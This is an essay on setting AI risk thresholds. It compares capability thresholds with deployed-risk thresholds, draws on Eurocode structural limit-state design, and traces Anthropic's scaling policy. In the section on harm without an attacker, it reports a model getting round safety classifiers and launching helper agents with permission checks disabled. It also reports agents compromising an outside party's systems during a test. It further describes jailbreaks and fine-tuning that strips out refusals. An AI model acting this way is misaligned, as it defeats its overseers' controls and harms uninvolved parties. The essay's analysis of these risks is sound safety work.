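# Setting AI risk thresholds: worst-case capability and the risk of the deployed model

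## Raw capability, safeguards and the risk of a released model

In AI safety, a threshold is a limit, set in advance, at which a model's developer has to act, which may mean adding protections, tightening security, restricting access or withholding the model. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and cover a short list of severe harms. The main ones are biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that humans can no longer control.

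Developers test AI models with safeguards removed to find the most dangerous things they can do, then release them with safeguards on. A model that writes working attack code in testing may refuse almost everyone who asks for it after release. A threshold can therefore apply either to the raw capability or to the risk of the released model, and the choice can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

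### One model in several configurations

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Users interact with these weights plus a set of safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a public assistant: training the model to refuse harmful requests, identity checks on customers, classifiers (programs that screen each request and answer), account bans, and cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks, the tricks that get past these protections. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but the other safeguards operate outside them, and a developer can switch much of that outer protection on or off for different users.

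A configuration is the model with one particular set of safeguards, tools and access rules. Five of them matter for thresholds.

| Configuration | Safeguards | Who can use it | Where the risk comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only test variant | Almost none: it answers nearly every request | The developer's testers | Theft or leakage of the weights |
| Version fine-tuned by an attacker | None: the attacker has trained the refusals away and may have added skills | Anyone with the weights, the expertise and the money | Deliberate misuse with nothing in the way |
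| Default public product | The full set | Anyone with an account | A very large number of users, some of whom look for gaps |
| Version for vetted users | Fewer refusals and filters in chosen fields | People and organisations the developer has approved | Wrong approvals, stolen accounts, mistakes by the model |
| Version used inside the company | Isolation, monitoring and security controls | Staff and automated research systems | The model's own actions on the company's systems |

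In September 2026 Anthropic announced one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, Fable 5.1 is the public product and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic also keeps a helpful-only version for testing. The *System Card* first describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" and, a few pages later, as having none, so readers cannot tell from the name alone what a given test measured.

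Figures from OpenAI show most clearly how far apart two configurations can be. Its Daybreak programme gives approved cybersecurity defenders less restricted versions of its models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completes advanced hacking requests, such as getting round a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier, removes the filters around the model, but the rate rose only to 2.0%, so the refusals trained into the weights could stop nearly all of these requests without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version for the upper tier, completed 95.0%. OpenAI nevertheless put GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same capability level, High, which is one step below its top level. A threshold based on capability alone therefore does not separate a product that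 completes 1.5% of these requests from one that completes 95.0%.

The terms of access also vary by model. In late November 2026, OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue users GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced refusals but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The safeguards around the model then no longer apply, and whoever has the weights can also train the model not to refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they simulated such an attack at OpenAI before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They assumed an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability, and then trained it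 further on biology and hacking. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused. Wallace and colleagues call this a flaw, because a determined attacker will use a modified version.

A developer's staff use a new model before customers do, and often give it more freedom to act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate safeguards for this internal use, including encrypted weights and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job.

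### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show everything it can do, through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Without it, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a safeguard. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because its safeguards led it to refuse to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and added biology training, the model beat the human expert baseline on the same test.

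A model's unsafeguarded capability is what it can do under strong elicitation with refusals, filters and monitoring removed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes the common ways to assess it. Developers compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, or test whether the new model removes a known bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. In the most demanding method, novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help.

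A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires action once a model reaches it. Anthropic's CB-1, for example, is the ability to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. This definition doesn't depend on who will use the model or what obstacles they will face. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1.

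A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model's abilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Other industries have set specific numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

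Koessler and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. But capability is easier to measure, and this has strongly influenced company policies. By December 2025, nine of the twelve published policies used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The names of thresholds can be misleading, as when OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by capability.

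### Inherent risk, residual risk and a simple formula

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. One formula covers both:

expected harmful successes = attempts × chance that safeguards fail × chance of success given the raw capability

Expected harm is the result multiplied by the harm per success. Attempts are the number of times someone tries to use the model for a particular kind of harm in a given period, such as a year. If the safeguards always fail, the middle factor is 1 and the formula gives the inherent risk. Using the safeguards' actual failure rate gives the residual risk. A capability threshold limits only the last factor, while a risk threshold limits the expected harm.

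Configurations differ mostly in the first two factors, the number of attempts and the chance that safeguards fail. The public product faces many attempts, but its safeguards are unlikely to fail on any one of them. Under vetted access, a harmful request is more likely to get through, so this configuration relies on approval checks to keep such requests rare. An attacker's fine-tuned copy has no safeguards left, so only the cost and difficulty of making one limit the number of attempts. The helpful-only variant is just as permissive, but it adds little misuse risk as long as nobody outside the test team gets access to it.

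Clymer and colleagues give a fuller version in which safeguards work by using up an attacker's time. They calculate risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Suppose an attacker needs r requests, which would take a time r/Q on the unprotected model, and loses a further E(r) getting round the safeguards. The chance of success that the attacker would have had at r/Q then arrives only at r/Q + E(r), and less patient attackers give up before that. Clymer and colleagues also estimate the risk with no AI assistant at all. Subtracting it from the residual risk leaves the assistant's own contribution. The same subtraction, with other available models and tools in the baseline, gives marginal risk, the amount that a release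 adds to what they already pose.

The factors in the formula do not change independently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides cyber risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts estimated how each factor would change in one attack scenario as AI systems scored higher on hacking tests, and language models standing in for experts did the same for nine scenarios. In these estimates, better AI increased the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, so a gain in capability can raise several factors at once. The estimates are rough, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Safeguards can also fail against many attackers at once, because a public jailbreak that works on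 every request helps every attacker who finds it.

Residual risk never reaches zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical engineering, a "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

### Harm without an attacker

The formula assumes a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second pathway to harm, in which a model with advanced hacking ability takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. This has already happened during an OpenAI test of hacking skill, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) compromised an outside party's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company involved.

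On this pathway, a model's propensity matters. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines propensity as what a system tends to do, as opposed to capability, which is what it can do. In the formula, the number of attempts becomes the number of tasks people give the model multiplied by the chance that it turns to a harmful action during a given task. Monitoring and containment replace refusals, which offer little protection when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

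During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. The company concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but even a rare tendency adds up over enough tasks. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", a change that a capability score would not show, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

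Methods for measuring propensity lag behind those for capability. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), most propensity indicators simply average some bias or tendency, because the field has lacked a formal model like the one used for capability, which compares a system's ability with a task's difficulty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model, includes several capability tests but only one propensity test, for honesty.

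### Two errors

A threshold can lead a developer to restrict a model whose deployed risk is low. Koessler and colleagues see this danger when companies ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but not how likely that harm is. Such restrictions burden legitimate users. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. That month, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut by about 85% the cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model. The affected questions had included ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. These burdens come from safeguards, but a threshold that requires stronger safeguards than the risk warrants imposes them unnecessarily.

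The opposite error is to approve a model whose safeguards later fail. More people look for weaknesses in them after release than before it. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. Because a novice's attempt takes a long time, the risk rose gradually and crossed the acceptable level three months later, which left time to restrict access. The three-month delay depends on the example's settings. For a harm that someone could complete in a few days, the one-month response time that Clymer and colleagues assume would be too slow. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict access in this way, because it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its update on safeguards and risk management, calls the overall effectiveness of safeguards uncertain.

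### Three positions

There are three main answers to the question of what thresholds should limit:

- Developers should set thresholds on unsafeguarded capability, because safeguards can fail and attackers can sometimes remove them.
- Developers should set thresholds on the risk of the deployed configuration, because harm depends on what people can actually get a model to do and on what it does unprompted.
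- Developers should set both and give each its own margin for error, much as structural engineers check a building separately for collapse and for everyday use.

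## How structural engineers check collapse and everyday use separately

Structural engineers check a design against collapse and, separately, against problems in everyday use, such as sagging floors. They call this method limit-state design. A limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer meets one of its design requirements.

In Europe, the general rules are in EN 1990, the head standard in the Eurocode family. Standards Malaysia's *Eurocode* (2010) reproduces the 2002 text of EN 1990 with a 2005 amendment. European standards bodies have since written a second generation of Eurocodes, but under BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the first generation stays in force in the UK, in most cases, until March 2028. Internationally, ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015) gives code writers the same limit-state concepts without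 detailed design values.

EN 1990 separates two kinds of limit state. Ultimate limit states concern the safety of people and of the structure, and include rupture, loss of balance and metal fatigue. Serviceability limit states concern how the structure works in normal use, the comfort of the people in it, and visible faults such as wide cracks. Engineers may leave out one of the two checks only if they can prove that the other covers it.

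### From one safety factor to several

Engineers used to design to an allowable stress (stress is force per unit of area). They divided the stress at which the material fails by a single safety factor, and made sure that the expected loads produced no more than the result. With a safety factor of 1.5, a steel that yields (starts to stretch permanently) at 355 N/mm² would have an allowable stress of 237 N/mm². According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics*, safety coefficients in these older codes had to cover every uncertainty and every gap in knowledge. Nobody had to state how likely a failure was. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) finds no formal reliability targets in codes before 1970, and says they entered codes of practice after 1985.

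Using a single factor for all loads assumes they are equally uncertain. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete floor quite accurately from its dimensions, but the heaviest snowfall of the next 50 years is much harder to predict. With the same factor on both, a roof that mostly carries snow ends up less safe than a floor that mostly carries its own weight.

The old method could also mislead when two loads oppose each other. Suppose a light roof presses down on its supports with 10 kN (about the weight of one tonne) and the expected wind lifts it with 8 kN. The net force is 2 kN downwards, so the roof appears to need no anchoring. Yet a wind force just over 25% above the expected one would lift it off. For checks of balance, EN 1990 recommends multiplying a helpful weight by 0.9 and a harmful wind load by 1.5. The net force is then 9 − 12 = −3 kN, or 3 kN upwards, so the roof needs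 anchors.

### The check against collapse

The calculation starts from characteristic values, which are standard cautious estimates of each load and strength. For a permanent load, such as the weight of the structure, the characteristic value is normally the mean. For wind and snow, it is a value with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of exceeding it at least once in 50 years is about 64%, so a building will probably face its characteristic wind in that time. For most materials, the characteristic strength is the value that only 5% of samples would fall below.

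Partial factors then make each quantity more pessimistic. EN 1990 recommends multiplying permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5 when they act against the structure. When a permanent load helps the structure, the factor in the usual strength check is 1.0. Engineers leave out helpful variable loads because they may not be present.

Engineers also divide the strength by a material factor. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists factors of 1.5 for concrete in compression, 1.3 for timber and 1.0 for steel. Steel needs no extra margin because its characteristic strength is already set so low that, in the paper's model, only one sample in 10,000 falls below it.

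Several variable loads rarely peak at the same moment. A full office and the worst storm in decades could coincide, but designing every building for all its peaks at once would waste material. Engineers therefore take one variable load at full value and reduce the others with a combination factor, written ψ₀. For an office with permanent load G, floor load Q and wind W, the recommended values give

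1.35 × G + 1.5 × Q + 1.5 × 0.6 × W

Engineers repeat the calculation with wind as the main load and the floor load multiplied by 0.7, then design for whichever result is worse. Two more factors, ψ₁ and ψ₂, give the lower loads that a structure carries more often. In buildings, a variable load exceeds its frequent value, ψ₁Q, about 1% of the time. A floor load exceeds its quasi-permanent value, ψ₂Q, about half the time.

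| Variable load | ψ₀ (alongside a leading load) | ψ₁ (frequent) | ψ₂ (quasi-permanent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office floors | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Storage floors | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wind | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Snow, most of Europe up to 1,000 m | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Storage floors have the highest factors because goods stay where people put them. The engineer finally calculates what the combined loads do to each part of the structure, for example how strongly they bend a beam. This design load effect, E_d, must not exceed the design resistance, R_d:

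E_d ≤ R_d

### The check on everyday use

The serviceability check has the same form, with a service limit C_d, such as a maximum sag, in place of the resistance:

E_d ≤ C_d

In checks of everyday use, the partial factors on loads and materials are normally 1.0. Engineers build in caution through the load they choose and the limit they set, both of which depend on the fault. A cracked partition wall stays cracked after the load has gone, so engineers normally check irreversible faults like this under the full characteristic load. A floor that bounces under a crowd stops when the crowd leaves, so they normally check reversible faults under the frequent load. They check long-term sagging and the look of the structure under the quasi-permanent load.

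EN 1990 leaves the everyday-use criteria for buildings to be agreed with the client on each project, although a country can set its own values. For footbridges, it recommends a maximum vertical deck acceleration of 0.7 m/s² under pedestrians, to limit discomfort.

Some serviceability limits also protect people's lives, although JCSS's *Target Reliability*, guidance from an international committee on structural safety, defines service failures as posing no danger to life. For railway bridges, EN 1990 puts some traffic-safety limits in the serviceability check. Too much vibration can loosen the stones under the track, and too much twist in the deck can derail a train, long before the bridge itself is in danger of breaking.

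### How rare a failure should be

Loads and strengths both vary, so every design keeps some chance of failure. Engineers express it with the reliability index, β. A structure fails when the load effect E exceeds the resistance R. If the difference between them follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

β = mean of (R − E) / standard deviation of (R − E)

Suppose a beam's resistance to bending averages 200 kilonewton-metres (kNm), with a standard deviation of 20. Loads on the beam produce a bending moment, which measures how strongly they bend it, and the largest moment in 50 years averages 105 kNm, with a standard deviation of 15. The difference between resistance and moment averages 95, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25, so β is 95/25 = 3.8. If the difference is normally distributed, the chance that the moment exceeds the resistance is about 7 in 100,000.

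For ordinary buildings over 50 years, EN 1990 sets a target reliability index (β) of 3.8 for ultimate limit states and 1.5 for irreversible serviceability failures. The second target allows about a 7 in 100 chance of lasting damage in service, roughly 900 times the accepted chance of collapse. The standard sets no target for reversible faults. The same collapse target for a single year is β = 4.7, or about one in a million, so figures should be compared over the same period.

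A concert hall needs a stricter target than a greenhouse. EN 1990 sorts structures into consequence classes by what would follow from a failure, and suggests a minimum β for each:

| Consequence class | Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Chance of failure | Extra factor on harmful loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1, low | Greenhouses, farm storage | 3.3 | about 5 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| CC2, medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
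| CC3, high | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | about 9 in a million | 1.1 |

The extra factor is one way to reach the target, but for the highest class EN 1990 normally gives preference to other measures, such as having an outside organisation check the design and inspect the work. Formichi, who chairs the committee for the standard, reports in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (2025) that the standard's second generation adds a class at each end, CC0 and CC4. He describes 3.8 as a "central" reference value and leaves the choice of target to national authorities.

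JCSS weighs the consequences of failure against the cost of making a structure safer. For the most common case it arrives at a one-year β of 4.2, which allows about ten times the failure probability of EN 1990's 4.7. If a failure would cost more than about ten times as much as the construction, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

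EN 1990 calls these probabilities notional values for comparing designs and setting factors, but they do not predict how many buildings will fall down. They leave out human error, which has a large influence on real failures. They also assume that competent people build the structure, its owner maintains it and its users load it as the designer expected. The last assumption no longer holds if an office becomes an archive.

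### Where the partial factors come from

Engineers rarely calculate β for an individual building. Instead, code writers do the probability calculations in advance and choose partial factors that should bring typical designs close to the target β. This is called calibration.

Engineers derive partial factors from a target reliability index, β. EN 1990's standard method sets the design load so that the actual load has a probability of Φ(−0.7β) of exceeding it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It sets the design strength so that the actual strength has a probability of Φ(−0.8β) of falling below it. With β = 3.8, these probabilities are about 4 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. The partial factor for the load is the design load divided by the characteristic load.

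For a permanent load with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, the design value is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10 = 1.27 times the mean. EN 1990 also allows a factor of 1.05 to 1.15 for errors in the engineer's model of the structure, which brings the combined factor to between 1.33 and 1.46. The recommended factor of 1.35 is within this range.

In practice, according to EN 1990, the factors came mainly from a long building tradition, and probability methods were used for later development. To test how well the results meet the target, Köhler and colleagues sized parts with the current factors in 810 design cases, covering nine combinations of material and failure type, and calculated β for each. The weighted average, 3.74, was very close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and 3 in a million. *Lifetime and annual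 structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also reports a large scatter, though with averages generally above the target.

Much of the spread in β comes from using the same factor, 1.5, for every variable load. When Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ, the best fit was 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. These factors reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24.

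The committee nevertheless kept 1.35 and 1.5. Formichi quotes *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, 2024), which urges caution because the theory is open to question, existing buildings have no record of failure that calls for urgent change, and the economic effects could be large. Köhler and colleagues also know of no reports of higher failure rates after about 20 years of use. That record supports the factors as a whole, but it cannot show that each design reaches 3.8, since failures at this level would be too rare to count. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of targets and factors as ongoing.

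### One beam, two results

An office floor beam shows how the two checks can give different results. The beam is an IPE 300, a standard I-shaped steel section 300 mm deep, made of S355 steel, which yields at 355 N/mm². It spans 7.5 m and rests freely on a support at each end. The floor slab keeps it from buckling sideways. It carries a permanent load of 10 kN per metre, including its own weight, and a variable load of 8 kN per metre.

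For the collapse check, the engineer applies the partial factors and finds the bending moment at mid-span:

design load = 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 8 = 25.5 kN/m

design moment = 25.5 × 7.5² / 8 ≈ 179 kNm

The resistance is the yield strength multiplied by the plastic section modulus, which expresses how much bending strength the shape of the section provides. For an IPE 300 this is 628 cm³, and the material factor is 1.0:

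design resistance = 628 cm³ × 355 N/mm² / 1.0 ≈ 223 kNm

The beam uses about 80% of its resistance and passes. It would pass even in a concert hall, where the extra factor of 1.1 would raise the design moment to 197 kNm.

For the service check, the engineer drops the partial factors and calculates how far the beam sags under the characteristic load of 10 + 8 = 18 kN/m:

deflection = 5wL⁴ / 384EI ≈ 42 mm

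Here w is the load per metre, L is the span, and E is the stiffness of steel, 210,000 N/mm². I measures how well the shape of the section resists bending, and is 8,356 cm⁴ for an IPE 300. A common limit on deflection is the span divided by 250, which is 30 mm here. The beam fails this check, although the load is almost a third lower than in the check it passed.

A deeper section, such as an IPE 360, would reduce the sag to about 22 mm. Stronger steel would not help, because all structural steels have practically the same stiffness. The engineer could also reconsider which load to check, since that depends on the purpose of the limit. Under the frequent load of 14 kN/m, the IPE 300 sags by 33 mm, which still exceeds the limit. If the limit is for appearance, EN 1990 prescribes the quasi-permanent load, here 12.4 kN/m, under which the beam sags by 29 mm and just meets the limit.

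A beam can also be stiff enough for everyday use but lack the required margin against collapse. If the same beam is shortened to 3 m and carries 80 kN/m of permanent and 80 kN/m of variable load, the design moment is about 257 kNm, well over the resistance of 223 kNm. The deflection is only about 10 mm, inside the limit of 12 mm.

Both calculations concern the same finished beam, installed in the building. The engineer changes the loads and checks strength in one calculation and stiffness in the other. Temporary conditions, such as a half-built frame, need separate checks.

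### Explosions, impacts and missing supports

On 16 May 1968 a gas explosion in a flat on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey tower block in east London, blew out load-bearing walls at one corner. The floors above lost their support and fell, bringing down the corner of the building below. Four people died. The builders had assembled the block from prefabricated concrete panels, and the joints between them could not redirect the load when a wall panel was lost.

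An ordinary collapse check can miss this weakness because it assumes every wall and column is in place. In 1970 Britain changed its building regulations for blocks of five or more storeys. Designers had to show that losing one structural part would cause only limited damage, or make that part strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kN/m².

Under a similar principle in EN 1990, an explosion, an impact or a human error must not cause damage out of proportion to the original event. Designers can remove the hazard, tie the parts of the building together, avoid structures that collapse without warning, or choose a form that survives the loss of a part. These measures give some protection against the human errors that the β targets leave out.

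EN 1990 classes such events as accidental design situations, which cover fire, explosion, impact and local failure. An engineer can add the force of the event to the other loads, or assume the event has already happened, delete a column or a length of wall from the model, and check whether the rest still stands. This notional removal needs no estimate of how strong the explosion was. In accidental design situations, the engineer reduces the partial factors on loads to 1.0 and the main variable load to its frequent or quasi-permanent value, since a rare accident is unlikely to coincide with a peak load.

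Even with these lighter loads, the check can be hard to pass. Suppose the office beam continues over a column into a second 7.5 m span, and the engineer removes that column, leaving the beam to span 15 m. Under the quasi-permanent load of 12.4 kN/m, the moment is 12.4 × 15² / 8 ≈ 349 kNm, but the beam's resistance is 223 kNm. The beam would fail in bending, even though it passed the ordinary collapse check with a fifth of its resistance to spare. The floor would then need other support, such as ties strong enough to let it hang between the remaining columns.

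Not every building has to pass this test. JCSS advises accepting lower reliability where loads are very uncertain, as in many accidental situations, because high reliability would cost too much. Under the second-generation text that Formichi presents, designers can assume most structures built to the Eurocodes are already robust enough. They add further measures where the relevant authority specifies them or the project's parties agree on them.

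## The case for thresholds on capability without safeguards

Supporters of thresholds on unsafeguarded capability ask what a model could do if its refusals, filters and monitoring all failed, much as structural engineers check some buildings as if a column were missing. They want the answer to determine which protections the model's developer must have. The developer can still sell a model that crosses the threshold, as long as those protections are in place.

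### Why leave the safeguards out

Safeguards can stop working suddenly, while the model's underlying capability stays the same. An outsider may find a jailbreak, the developer may give vetted access to the wrong person, or a thief may copy the weights.

Suppose a model meets a limit on deployed risk because its safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful attempts. A universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, could let nearly all of those attempts through. If nothing else changed, expected harm would rise almost a thousandfold. A capability threshold accounts for this failure because it is based on what the model can do without safeguards.

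Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop someone who has a copy of its weights. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that an attacker could almost certainly remove this training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. It therefore defined its thresholds by what a model knows and can do, whether or not safety features stop it from cooperating. Filters are harder to get past, but still imperfect. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), including outside testers working for rewards, found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against Anthropic's new classifier-based filters, for which the company had fixes.

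Developers can also measure capability earlier than deployed risk, because they can test a half-trained model before anyone has built filters for it. Such a model may already be worth stealing. For this reason, Anthropic separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. A limit on the risk of the released product does not cover the months before release.

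Early capability results give a developer time to prepare safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons, but it had improved on related tasks. Anthropic decided to build stronger protections for its next, most advanced model before knowing whether that model would need them. The protections were ready when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, the model's raw capability is close to what the developer deploys. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss before its release. Anthropic's 2023 policy required that experts attack a dangerous model with its safeguards on and fail to get seriously harmful help. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with public weights might never pass this test. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on a company's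 servers, because an attacker has to jailbreak or steal it and may fail to do either.

A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to judge its own safeguards favorably, and outsiders can rarely check its judgment. An optimistic estimate of the safeguards can bring a dangerous model below a limit on deployed risk, but it doesn't affect whether a capability threshold requires the company to act. Anthropic also measured risk against a baseline of search engines and textbooks that excluded rivals' language models, reasoning that another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

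### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy based on this position. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU.

Under Anthropic's policy, if a model reached a specified capability, the company had to have specified protections in place or else pause training or delay release. These commitments covered catastrophes that a model directly caused, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic grouped the capabilities and protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

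| Level in 2023 | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, too weak or unreliable to add much risk | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Refusal training, usage rules, misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; states can succeed only at significant expense | Expert red-teaming, stronger detection, fast response to jailbreaks |
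| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability, or if further work, such as fine-tuning or adding better prompts and tools, could bring it out for less than 1% of the model's training cost. Anthropic also committed to trying to keep refusals from hiding such abilities in its tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, states more explicitly that testers should assume jailbreaks and theft can happen, and should test models without safety mechanisms. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it tested several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, alongside the ordinary ones. For many of the dangerous-capability tests, it used whichever snapshot scored highest.

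A model gains ability during training, and thorough tests take time, so it could pass a dangerous level before its developer notices. To leave a buffer, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally able model without any improvement in training methods.

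Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger them, and training may continue to 396 units before the next test. The dangerous level is about 1.5 times that, which is the remaining margin for error. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable without changing its original training.

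If a test triggered before the stronger security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the alarm was false, the company would write new tests. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

In a review a year later, in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026). These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It also admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and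 rough predictions.

Both admissions weaken the case for capability thresholds. Testing without safeguards keeps people from being falsely reassured by optimism about the safeguards, but they can be just as falsely reassured by a score from a test that fails to bring out the model's full capability. The example also treats 600 and 100 as known numbers. In practice nobody knew where the dangerous level lay, so nobody could tell whether a test triggered at a sixth of that level or at nine-tenths.

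Version 2.0, published the same month, dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure. Testers now had to match the effort of a realistic attacker and informally forecast how much further a model might improve. Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a required written case that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not make that case for a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

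Two smaller updates followed in 2025. Version 2.1 added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main weapons threat at this level required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. So the argument from safeguard failure rests more on jailbreaks than on stolen weights, at least for this threat.

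In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic now reports regularly on the overall risk of its models, taking safeguards into account, and keeps capability thresholds mainly as part of its recommendations to the whole industry.

### The difficulty of ruling a capability out

A developer can use a capability threshold only if it can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its CBRN-3 threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it activated them as a precaution. It released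 the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same time.

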